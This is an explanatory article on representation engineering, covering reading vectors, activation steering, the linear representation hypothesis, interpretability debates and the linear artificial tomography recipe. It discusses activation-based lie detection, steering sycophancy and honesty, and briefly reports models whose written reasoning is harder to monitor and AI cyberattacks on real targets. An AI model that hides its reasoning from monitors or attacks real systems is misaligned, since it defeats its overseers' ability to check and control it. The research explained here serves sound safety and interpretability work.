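# Representation engineering and contrastive reading vectors

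## What does it mean to read a concept from a model's activations?

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for finding how a neural network encodes high-level concepts, such as honesty, fear or power, and for changing the network's behavior by altering that encoding. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A researcher gives the model pairs of texts that differ in the concept of interest, records the numbers the model computes while processing each text, and looks for a consistent difference between the two sets. The researcher can then use that difference to measure the concept in new texts. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out the approach under this name, and most later work uses its vocabulary.

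### From text to numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of "cat", which might become token 1777. The model then looks up a long list of numbers for each token. At this stage the list doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same list whether the text is about rivers or loans.

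Context comes in through the layers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of them (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and every layer adds something to the list at every token position. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other part, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a plain sum:

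list after this layer = list after the previous layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those probabilities.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A 20-token prompt in a 96-layer model produces 1,920 activations, so reading a concept requires choosing a token and a layer. By default, Zou and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its next prediction. Middle layers often work best. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of six properties, including refusal and sycophancy, in which the 15th of 28 layers gave the best results.

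Two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. Likewise, a list of 4,000 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where the usual formulas for distance and angle still apply. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that rotating the whole space, and the model's internal matrices to match, would not change what the model does. So there is no particular reason to expect the 700th number in the list to mean something by itself. It makes more sense to look for meaning in directions, which may combine thousands of coordinates.

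### Directions and scores

A direction is an arrow in this space, written as a list of numbers the same length as an activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the activation's score along the direction, called the *dot product*. The score is large and positive when the activation points the same way as the arrow, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite ways.

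Suppose each activation has only three numbers. A text about a happy event produces the activation (3, 1, 2), and a text about a sad event produces (1, 1, −2). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the direction (2, 0, 4).

| Text | Activation | Dot product with (2, 0, 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My daughter took her first steps today." | (3, 1, 2) | 6 + 0 + 8 | 14 |
| "My dog died this morning." | (1, 1, −2) | 2 + 0 − 8 | −6 |
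| "I got the job." | (2, 5, 1) | 4 + 0 + 4 | 8 |

The midpoint between the first two scores is 4, so the third text falls on the happy side, though not as far as the first text. Its second number, 5, is the largest in the table but does not affect its score, because the two original texts had the same second number.

The score of 8 has no unit. Doubling the arrow's length would double every score, so researchers often scale the arrow to length one, or also divide by the activation's length (which gives the cosine similarity, from −1 to 1). Either way, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A worse problem with the toy example is that one text is about a child and the other about a dog, so the arrow may partly measure the difference between children and dogs. Practitioners deal with this by using many closely matched pairs, and linear artificial tomography, the three-step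 recipe of Zou and colleagues, is one way to organize that work. An arrow obtained from contrasting inputs and used for scoring is called a *reading vector*.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested a real version of the example in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored user messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. Good news and milestones, such as a daughter's first steps, raised the "happy" and "proud" scores, and messages about loss or threat raised "sad" and "afraid". In another test, they used a fixed sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores changed with the dose, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone because the wording hardly changed.

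### The linear assumption

Why should a single arrow capture something like happiness at all? The method rests on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds at least roughly to one direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version: an activation h is the sum of one vector for each concept present,

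h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If that is right, it explains why the dot product works. The score of h along a happiness vector v is c₁·v + c₂·v + … + cₙ·v. Any concept whose vector is at right angles to v adds zero, so the score measures only happiness if this is true of all the other concepts. Otherwise, some of them also affect the score. Braun calls such concepts entangled, and gives an old example from word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse" because the gender vector also carries information about occupation.

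Reading a concept doesn't require the full formula. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) requires only a score that consistently rises or consistently falls as the property becomes more present. Even this requirement can hold for one concept and fail for another. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the concept in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name the model, layer, concept and dataset, and that nobody should assume it holds beyond them.

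Whether a concept can be read from a model's activations can depend on how the experimenter defines it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from the activations of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Classifiers that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations did encode the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than by color. When a reading fails, the concept may be missing, or the model may only represent it in different terms from the ones the experimenter chose.

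Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offered a partial explanation for why directions appear. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they analyzed a simplified model of language and showed that the next-token training objective, together with the usual training algorithm, favors linear representations. They confirmed some of their predictions on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. But as Lee and colleagues note, the proof covers only the last layer, and experimenters keep finding the clearest directions in the middle ones. Nobody has explained this mismatch, so for now researchers need to check the linear assumption case by case.

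### Reading and control

Everything so far is *reading*, which means computing a score without changing the activation. *Control*, or steering, means changing the activation while the model runs. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the arrow. In the toy example, adding half of (2, 0, 4) to the activation of "I got the job" gives (3, 5, 3) and raises its score from 8 to 18.

That rise proves nothing, because adding a vector to an activation always moves the activation in the vector's direction. The informative result of a control experiment is the text the model produces afterwards. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a vgel.me blog post about a small open model, gives an early demonstration. It builds a happiness vector from prompts telling the model to act extremely happy or extremely sad, then asks the model what being an AI feels like. With no vector, the model answered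 that it had no feelings. With the vector added, it called being an AI "absolutely fantastic", and with the vector subtracted, it wrote about feeling worthless. In code, the intervention is a single addition at each chosen layer.

Sofroniew and colleagues later measured similar effects in a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On average, steering with a "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points, and steering with a "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

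Researchers can use the same vector to read a concept from a model's activations and to steer the model, but Zou and colleagues warn that a vector that reads well may steer badly. They put more trust in one that does both, because reading alone establishes only a correlation between activations and a concept. Braun studied how reading relates to steering across 36 datasets of assistant behavior and personality, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the vector.

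### How to tell whether a reading works

An arrow will nearly always separate the texts that produced it, so the test has to use new ones. An *in-distribution test* uses new texts of the same kind. If the arrow came from 100 one-line diary entries, the test uses other diary entries from the same source. An *out-of-distribution test* uses a different kind of text, such as film reviews, customer complaints or messages in another language. This test is harder and usually more informative, because an arrow that picked up some habit of the diary writers, such as using exclamation marks on good days, could separate new diary entries perfectly and still fail on film reviews.

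Sofroniew and colleagues made their emotion vectors from short stories they had asked the model to write, then tested them on web documents and chat logs. In one test, Zou and colleagues derived a truthfulness direction from 50 items in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and applied it to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Older work on word vectors shows that results can drop sharply on new material. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

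Many papers summarize the results of such tests with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three happy texts score 14, 8 and 3, and three sad texts score 5, −2 and −6. There are nine ways to pair a happy text with a sad one, and the happy text scores higher in every pair except 3 against 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 usually means that the vector points in the opposite direction from the concept.

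The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a detector's threshold works badly. If the six texts came from a new source where every score was 20 points higher, their order would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.89. But a detector that labels texts happy when they score above 4, the halfway mark from the earlier example, would label all six happy and be right half the time.

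The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the concept is. A lie detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages would normally have an AUROC of about 0.95 or better. If one message in 10,000 contains a lie, then in a million messages the detector catches 90 lies and wrongly flags roughly 10,000 honest messages.

### What a high score does not show

A high score means that an activation is similar, along one direction, to the activations from example texts that had the concept. It does not show that the model believes, intends or feels anything.

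Reading an emotion from a model's activations does not establish that the model feels it, though emotion vectors invite that inference more strongly than other concept vectors do. The "happy" score rises when a user reports good news, which reflects the content of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of anyone's emotional state, including the assistant character's. They also state that their results do not imply subjective experience. The model's own reports are little help, because adding a single vector was enough to change Mistral's description of itself from delighted to miserable.

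Intention raises a similar problem. To predict the next word of a crime novel, a model needs to encode that a character is planning a poisoning, so a "malice" vector may well score high throughout the chapter without the model planning anything. Zou and colleagues distinguish *concepts*, which a model judges in a text, from *functions*, which it carries out, such as lying, and they collect activations differently for the two. This helps to separate a text about lying from an answer that is a lie, but it leaves open whether a false answer given under instructions involves anything like an intention to deceive.

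Zou and colleagues claimed more about belief than a reading can support. Their truthfulness direction picked correct answers on TruthfulQA more often than the Llama 2 chat models did under standard scoring. They concluded that the models scored low largely because of dishonesty, meaning that the models gave answers at odds with what they internally held to be true. But a direction can separate true answers from false ones even if the model doesn't rely on it when answering. Lee and colleagues make the general point that decoding a feature from an activation doesn't show that later computation uses it, and that only an intervention can test whether it does. Even a successful intervention shows that the direction affects the output, which isn't enough to establish a belief.

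## Where did representation engineering come from?

Researchers extracted meaningful directions from neural networks for about ten years before the practice had a name. They started with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and later tried the same vector arithmetic on the activations of language models.

### Arithmetic on words

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that word vectors support a crude kind of analogy. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the closest word to the result, excluding those three, is "queen". The usual test makes this exclusion, and without it the closest word is often "king" itself. Even so, the result suggested that going from a male word to its female counterpart means adding roughly the same vector each time.

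Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to measure gender stereotypes. One pair of words gives a noisy arrow, so they took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the differences within the pairs varied most. They then removed this gender direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as the names of occupations. For a word vector w and a gender direction g of length one, the edited vector is

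w′ = w − (w · g)g

and its dot product with g is exactly zero. Zou and colleagues later applied both calculations to language models. They found directions by taking the first principal component of paired differences, and one of their ways to suppress a concept was the same subtraction.

Setting a word's score on the gender direction to zero didn't remove all of its gender information, though. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that words with the same original bias still sat close together after this edit, so a simple classifier could sort them by that bias. Meanwhile, researchers who worked on images were finding directions in classifiers, where they called them concept activation vectors, and in image generators.

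### Changing a model while it runs

Activations change with the context, so it wasn't obvious that adding and subtracting them would still achieve anything useful. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues picked a sentence, then used the standard training algorithm to search for a vector that would make GPT-2 write that sentence when they added it to the model's activations, without changing the model's weights. The search nearly always succeeded, but it had to be repeated for every sentence. Adding the difference between vectors for positive and negative sentences could also shift the sentiment of new ones.

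In early 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a simple subtraction. They were studying a small network that had learned to find cheese in a maze, and they subtracted its activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. When they removed this "cheese vector" during later runs, the agent mostly behaved as if the cheese weren't there. They could also draw the agent to other parts of the maze by changing a single activation.

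They then tried the same trick on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. For one vector they used the prompts "Love" and "Hate":

new activation = old activation + 5 × (activation for "Love" − activation for "Hate")

With this addition at an early layer, the model continued an angry opening with affectionate text. Another vector, made from a sentence about constantly discussing weddings and its negation, led the model to bring up weddings in unrelated stories. Turner's group named the technique *activation addition*. It needs only two short prompts, with no training or labelled data. But "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and a single pair gives no way to separate the intended difference from the rest. The group also chose the layer and the multiplier of 5 by trial and error.

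In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published *inference-time intervention*, which used far more data. They collected true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and trained a separate linear classifier on the output of every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) in a LLaMA model. They kept the few dozen heads whose classifiers were most accurate. While the model wrote an answer, they pushed the output of those heads toward the average for true answers. On Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The training labels came from the same benchmark as the test, so the size of that gain is a poor guide to how well the method would work on other questions. Still, the result showed that a direction could affect something as abstract as truthfulness. Contrast-consistent search had found a truth direction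 without labels the year before, though its inventors used it mainly for reading.

### The paper that named the field

By October 2023, people were already finding directions, scoring texts with them and adding them to running models. Zou and colleagues supplied the name and a common procedure, which they applied to a much wider range of subjects, including power-seeking, risk, emotion, bias and memorized text. They said their work differed from activation addition because it combined reading experiments with control experiments and introduced a way to build the control into a model's weights.

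That second innovation came from a problem with fixed vectors, which push every input the same way regardless of its content. Zou and colleagues instead computed a new vector for each input. They ran the input under two opposing prompts, such as one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty, and used the difference between the two sets of activations. This *contrast vector* worked considerably better than a fixed one but required extra computation every time the model ran. To avoid that extra computation, they trained small add-on weight matrices until the model's activations on an ordinary prompt matched those the contrast vector would have produced. With this method, which they called low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), the model runs at its normal speed after training.

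They reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA over the unmodified model and claimed the best result to date. Their main TruthfulQA tests used multiple-choice questions, while Li's group had scored written answers, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

Zou and colleagues also wrote that their view of cognition had no existing analogue in machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of earlier work, which covers word vectors, linear probes and Turner's additions. It seems that most of the components already existed, but nobody had yet combined them into a general program for AI safety.

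### Averages, and a flood of papers

In December 2023, Nina Panickssery (then publishing as Nina Rimsky) and colleagues, including Turner, fixed the main weakness of activation addition by using hundreds of pairs instead of one. Each pair in *contrastive activation addition* consists of the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end. One letter stands for the behavior of interest, such as flattering the user, and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference between activations at the answer letter:

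v = average over all questions of (activation with the behavior's letter − activation with the other letter)

If option A shows the behavior in half of the questions and option B shows it in the rest, the difference between the letters largely cancels out across the pairs, which could not happen with a single pair. Panickssery's group tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 chat models, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The vectors changed behavior even in models that the group had already fine-tuned or given a system prompt for the same purpose, with little loss of general ability.

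The method took little compute and open models were easy to get, and the literature grew fast. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), released that February, reviewed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 from the previous twelve months. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), came out the same month, and each group believed its survey was the first.

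The two groups disagree about what the field includes. Bartoszcze and colleagues, like Zou, include both reading and control. Wehner and colleagues define the field as manipulating a model's representations to control its behavior, so reading a concept without changing anything is only a preliminary step. Under their definition, a lie detector that reads activations without changing them would not count as representation engineering.

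In return, their definition covers a wider range of techniques for control. They sort methods by how a researcher identifies the concept:

- **Input reading** collects activations on texts related to the concept and calculates a direction from them. Activation addition and contrastive activation addition both belong here.
- **Output optimization** starts from the desired output and searches for a change in activations that produces it, as Subramani's group did.
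- **Unsupervised feature learning** first breaks activations into a large number of features without naming any concept, then looks for the relevant one.

The remaining choices are what shape to assume for the concept (a line or something curved) and whether to change the activations or the weights.

Wehner and colleagues also pooled published comparisons and concluded that representation engineering tends to control behavior better than prompting or fine-tuning. That conclusion deserves some caution, because people who propose a method usually choose what to compare it with. They call for proper benchmarks, and list reliability, long outputs and steering several concepts at once among the unsolved problems. Bartoszcze and colleagues explain why steering several concepts at once is hard. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts' directions must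 overlap, so one intervention can strengthen or cancel another.

### The quarrel over neurons and circuits

The 2023 paper also challenged *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks from their parts. These parts are usually neurons (single units inside a feed-forward layer) or circuits (connected units that perform a task together). One well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

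Zou and colleagues borrowed two terms from cognitive neuroscience to describe the disagreement. On the *Sherringtonian* view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition results from specific connections between neurons. This view suits the knee-jerk reflex, where researchers can trace the signal from the tendon to the spinal cord and back to the muscle. On the *Hopfieldian* view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition comes from patterns across populations of neurons, which researchers can describe as positions and movements in a space. Zou and colleagues argued that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but had less success with complex ones, so AI researchers should work from the top down and treat representations as the basic unit.

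Zou and colleagues argued that, in practice, finding a circuit took a lot of manual work, while a reading vector could already help with honesty or power-seeking. They also argued that circuits could not fully explain a network even in principle. Researchers had removed entire layers from residual networks, the family that includes transformers, and the networks had mostly kept working. Zou and colleagues called such findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

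That inference is too quick, because a circuit can have redundant components. The researchers who traced the Mary-and-John circuit, whom Zou and colleagues cite, found backup attention heads that took over when they disabled the main ones. Redundancy makes a circuit harder to find but doesn't rule it out. The appeal to "More Is Different", an essay by the physicist P. W. Anderson, is stronger. Even a complete description of a model's circuits might be at the wrong level for someone who wants to know whether the model is lying.

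Mechanistic researchers mostly responded by improving their own tools. Many turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. They pointed out that a dictionary can turn up concepts nobody thought to look for, unlike methods that start from a chosen concept. Contrastive vectors have this limitation because a researcher can't write contrasting prompts for a kind of misbehavior that nobody has imagined. But in March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, and cut back its work on them.

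Dan Hendrycks, the senior author of the 2023 paper, repeated the criticism two months later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay written with Laura Hiscott. They argued that years of investment had produced little of practical use, and that people should not expect to compress such a large model into an explanation a person could follow. They wanted research to start from high-level behavior and representations and work downwards. Their compression argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will explain a whole model, but it is much weaker against partial explanations. A concept direction is itself an extreme compression, since it reduces thousands of numbers to one score.

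### Back to single neurons

Both camps had largely given up on individual neurons, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. In 2026 several groups reconsidered individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in feed-forward layers describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons.

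In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its original evidence. The most famous confusing neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks it detects the pointed, V-shaped outline that both have. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model that Turner's group had steered. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

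Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, which Nanda objected that Cammarata had defined too loosely. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worried that a neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. Anyone who prefers to study whole populations of neurons would make much the same point.

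In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a larger Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description.

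Two weeks later, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows program, published a pair of studies that looked at how neurons affect the output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the Bible. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to alter many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so knowledge is spread across neurons, much as one would expect from the population view.

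The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is more directly relevant to reading vectors. It used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This work also makes the old quarrel look less fundamental. As Shone and Dunlap explain, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the model's running total, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. If a₁ is the first neuron's strength and w₁ its vector, then

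feed-forward contribution = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

and the contribution's score along a reading vector v is

a₁(w₁ · v) + a₂(w₂ · v) + … + aₙ(wₙ · v).

A researcher who gets a surprising honesty score can, in principle, list the neurons that raised it, though attention also contributes and has to be accounted for separately. This bottom-up description is short and probably more informative than the single direction if a handful of neurons account for most of the score, but the direction is the better summary if ten thousand neurons each add a little. Which case applies may well vary by concept.

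### Use in the laboratories

Interpretability researchers now use directions routinely. Shone and Dunlap write that most current interpretability tools are built on things such as probes, steering vectors, learned features, and models that describe activations in words. Researchers at Anthropic have built persona vectors for character traits and the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

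The same company's interpretability team was long the best-known group pursuing the bottom-up program. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted away from fully decomposing models and toward work, at several levels of abstraction, that could help with safety within about 18 months. He gave practical reasons for the change and didn't present it as a defeat for circuits. The first reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly, in training as well as in deployment. His team also investigates incidents, including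 cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and often needs to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

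## How does linear artificial tomography extract a direction?

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) is modeled on brain scanning. To find out how the brain responds to faces, a neuroscientist shows volunteers faces and other objects, records their brain activity, and fits a statistical model to the difference. Similarly, Zou and colleagues design texts that vary in one concept, collect a language model's activations on them, and fit a linear model to get a direction.

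One example is utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write pairs of everyday scenarios and rank them from the point of view of a typical American. Other workers then re-ranked the scenarios, and the researchers removed any that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs. The scenarios in one pair differ only in whether the narrator eats an apple or a Tide pod (a capsule of laundry detergent) that looks sweet but turns out to be sour. The apple scenario is the more pleasant one. To test a scoring method, researchers score each scenario separately and count how often the more pleasant one gets the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

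### Putting the text in a template

If a chat model sees only the sentence about the apple, it has no particular reason to work out how pleasant the experience was. Zou and colleagues therefore wrap each stimulus in a task template. For a concept, the general form is:

> Consider the amount of ⟨concept⟩ in the following: ⟨stimulus⟩
> The amount of ⟨concept⟩ is

In the utility version, the concept is happiness, and the prompt ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". The next word has to be something like "high" or "low", so the activations at this point should reflect the model's estimate. The researcher keeps only these activations.

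To extract a direction for a function such as honesty, the researcher gives the model two opposite instructions and follows each with the same response, word for word. The instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the response is a true statement. Since the response doesn't change, any difference between the activations on it must come from the instruction. Zou and colleagues use only chat models for this, because the model has to follow the instruction.

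| Subject | Concept template: the model considers | Function template: the model plays |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | the truthfulness of an answer | an honest or a dishonest person |
| Morality | the acceptability of an action | a highly moral or a highly immoral person |
| Power | the amount of power in a scenario | an ambitious, power-seeking person or a docile, power-aversive one |

The concept templates for morality and power end where the model's reply would begin, rather than with a half-finished sentence.

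Zou and colleagues report that accuracy on the utility task drops greatly when they give the model the scenarios without the template. But some models don't need one. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar analysis on the same task with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single vector. Without a template, the first principal component ranked 73.9% of the pairs correctly, nearly matching the 74.6% of BERT-large, an older model trained on the labelled dataset. This may be because an embedding model is built to summarize a text, whereas a chat model's activation at the end of a bare sentence mostly helps to predict how the text continues.

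Freire and colleagues also tried four templates with wording such as "How pleasant is the following scenario?" Results varied more between templates when they used a few principal components than when they used many. LAT uses only one component, so it makes sense to try several wordings before trusting a result.

### Choosing a token and a layer

The next step is to run every templated stimulus through the model and save the activations. Zou and colleagues write the resulting set for a concept c as

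A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(sᵢ))[−1] | sᵢ ∈ S }

Here S is the set of stimuli and sᵢ is one of them, such as the apple scenario. T_c puts sᵢ into the template. Rep runs the model M on the result and returns the activations at all token positions, and [−1] selects the activation at the last position. With 100 scenarios, A_c contains 100 activations for each layer.

Researchers can compute a separate reading vector from each layer's activations and keep the one that does best on validation examples, so they don't need to pick a layer in advance. For concepts such as probability and risk, Zou and colleagues extracted the vectors from 50 pairs and chose the layer using another 25.

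In the utility template, the last token is "is". A researcher could also use the activation at the word "happiness", which appears in the prompt twice. It has to be the second occurrence, which follows the scenario, because chat models of this kind process text from left to right and the activation at the first can't contain anything about the scenario. Zou and colleagues found that the second "happiness" gives high accuracy in the middle layers, while the last token does so in the middle and later layers. They use the last token by default, except with encoder models, which process the whole text at once and don't continue it. For those models, the template ends with the stimulus and the activation comes from the concept word.

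The choice of token matters more when the user pushes for a particular answer. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in which the user gives a random opinion about the amount of happiness and then asks for the model's view. They still used the reading vectors from ordinary prompts. For comparison, they asked the Llama 2 chat models directly for a rating on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high".

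| Model | Source of the score | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, misleading prompt | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Asking the model | 80.3% | 57.7% | 28.1% |
| 7B | Last token | 79.2% | 67.8% | 14.4% |
| 7B | "Happiness" token | 76.5% | 74.6% | 2.4% |
| 70B | Asking the model | 83.9% | 73.3% | 12.6% |
| 70B | Last token | 79.4% | 73.5% | 7.4% |
| 70B | "Happiness" token | 79.6% | 79.1% | 0.6% |

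The falls in the last column are relative, so the drop from 79.2% to 67.8% is a loss of 11.4 percentage points, or 14.4% of the original accuracy. In the smaller model, reading from the "happiness" token is slightly less accurate on ordinary prompts, but the user's opinion barely changes its accuracy. A likely explanation is that the model prepares its answer at the last token, so the activation there also reflects any tendency to agree with the user.

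This advantage doesn't always hold. For science questions from ARC-Challenge, the concept word was "truthfulness", which the tokenizer splits into "truth", "ful" and "ness". In the 70B model, misleading prompts reduced accuracy by 28.6% at "ness", 22.5% at the last token and 15.4% at "truth". The tokens of a concept word are therefore worth testing separately.

For a function, one activation per text isn't enough, because the model has to keep up the behavior at every word. Zou and colleagues collect two sets:

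A_f^± = { Rep(M, T_f^±(qᵢ, aᵢᵏ))[−1] | (qᵢ, aᵢ) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |aᵢ| }

The plus sign marks the template with the instruction to show the behavior, and the minus sign marks the one with the opposite or reference instruction. Each qᵢ is the rest of the user's request, aᵢ is the response, and aᵢᵏ is the response cut off after k tokens. A response of eight tokens therefore gives eight activations under each instruction. One run over the full response under each instruction collects all eight, since later tokens can't affect the activations at earlier ones.

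The vgel.me post does this with a short script. Each prompt has an instruction containing either "honest" or "untruthful", followed by the opening of one of about 300 simple facts. The script uses every possible opening of each fact, from the first token to a few tokens before the end, so the shortest are "The" and "The Earth". Collecting the activations from Mistral-7B and fitting a direction for each layer took just over a minute.

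### From differences to a reading vector

The researcher now pairs up the activations and subtracts one from the other. For two stimuli s₀ and s₁ whose activations are H(s₀) and H(s₁), the result is

D = normalize(H(s₀) − H(s₁))

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the apple scenario produces (5, 4) and the Tide pod scenario (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length √(4² + 3²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. The table adds two more pairs from the dataset and a made-up one about keys. All the numbers are invented.

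| Subtraction | Difference | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Eating an apple − eating a Tide pod | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Mother comes along on a first date − mother insists on texts during it | (−8, 6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Cancer diagnosis on a birthday − on a wedding day | (4, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Losing your keys − finding them | (−12, −9) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average difference, which is zero here. It then finds the arrow v of length one that makes this sum as large as possible:

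(D₁ · v)² + (D₂ · v)² + … + (Dₙ · v)²

For the arrow (1, 0) the sum is 4 × 0.8² = 2.56, and for (0, 1) it is 4 × 0.6² = 1.44. No slanted arrow gives a larger sum than (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the first principal component and the reading vector. In every pair, the first number is higher for the more pleasant scenario. The second number also varies, but not consistently with pleasantness. Without the scaling, the pair about the keys would count nine times as much as the one about the apple, because its difference is three times as long and the formula squares it.

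The arrow (−1, 0) gives the same sum, so PCA doesn't determine which arrow points toward happiness. To choose the sign, researchers need some examples where they know the right answer. Floyed (2024) adapted the original Python code for another project in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*. This version counts how often the labelled example has the highest score in its group and how often it has the lowest, and it flips the arrow if the lowest is more common. Here (1, 0) gives the apple scenario a score of 5 and the Tide pod scenario 1, so the arrow stays as it is.

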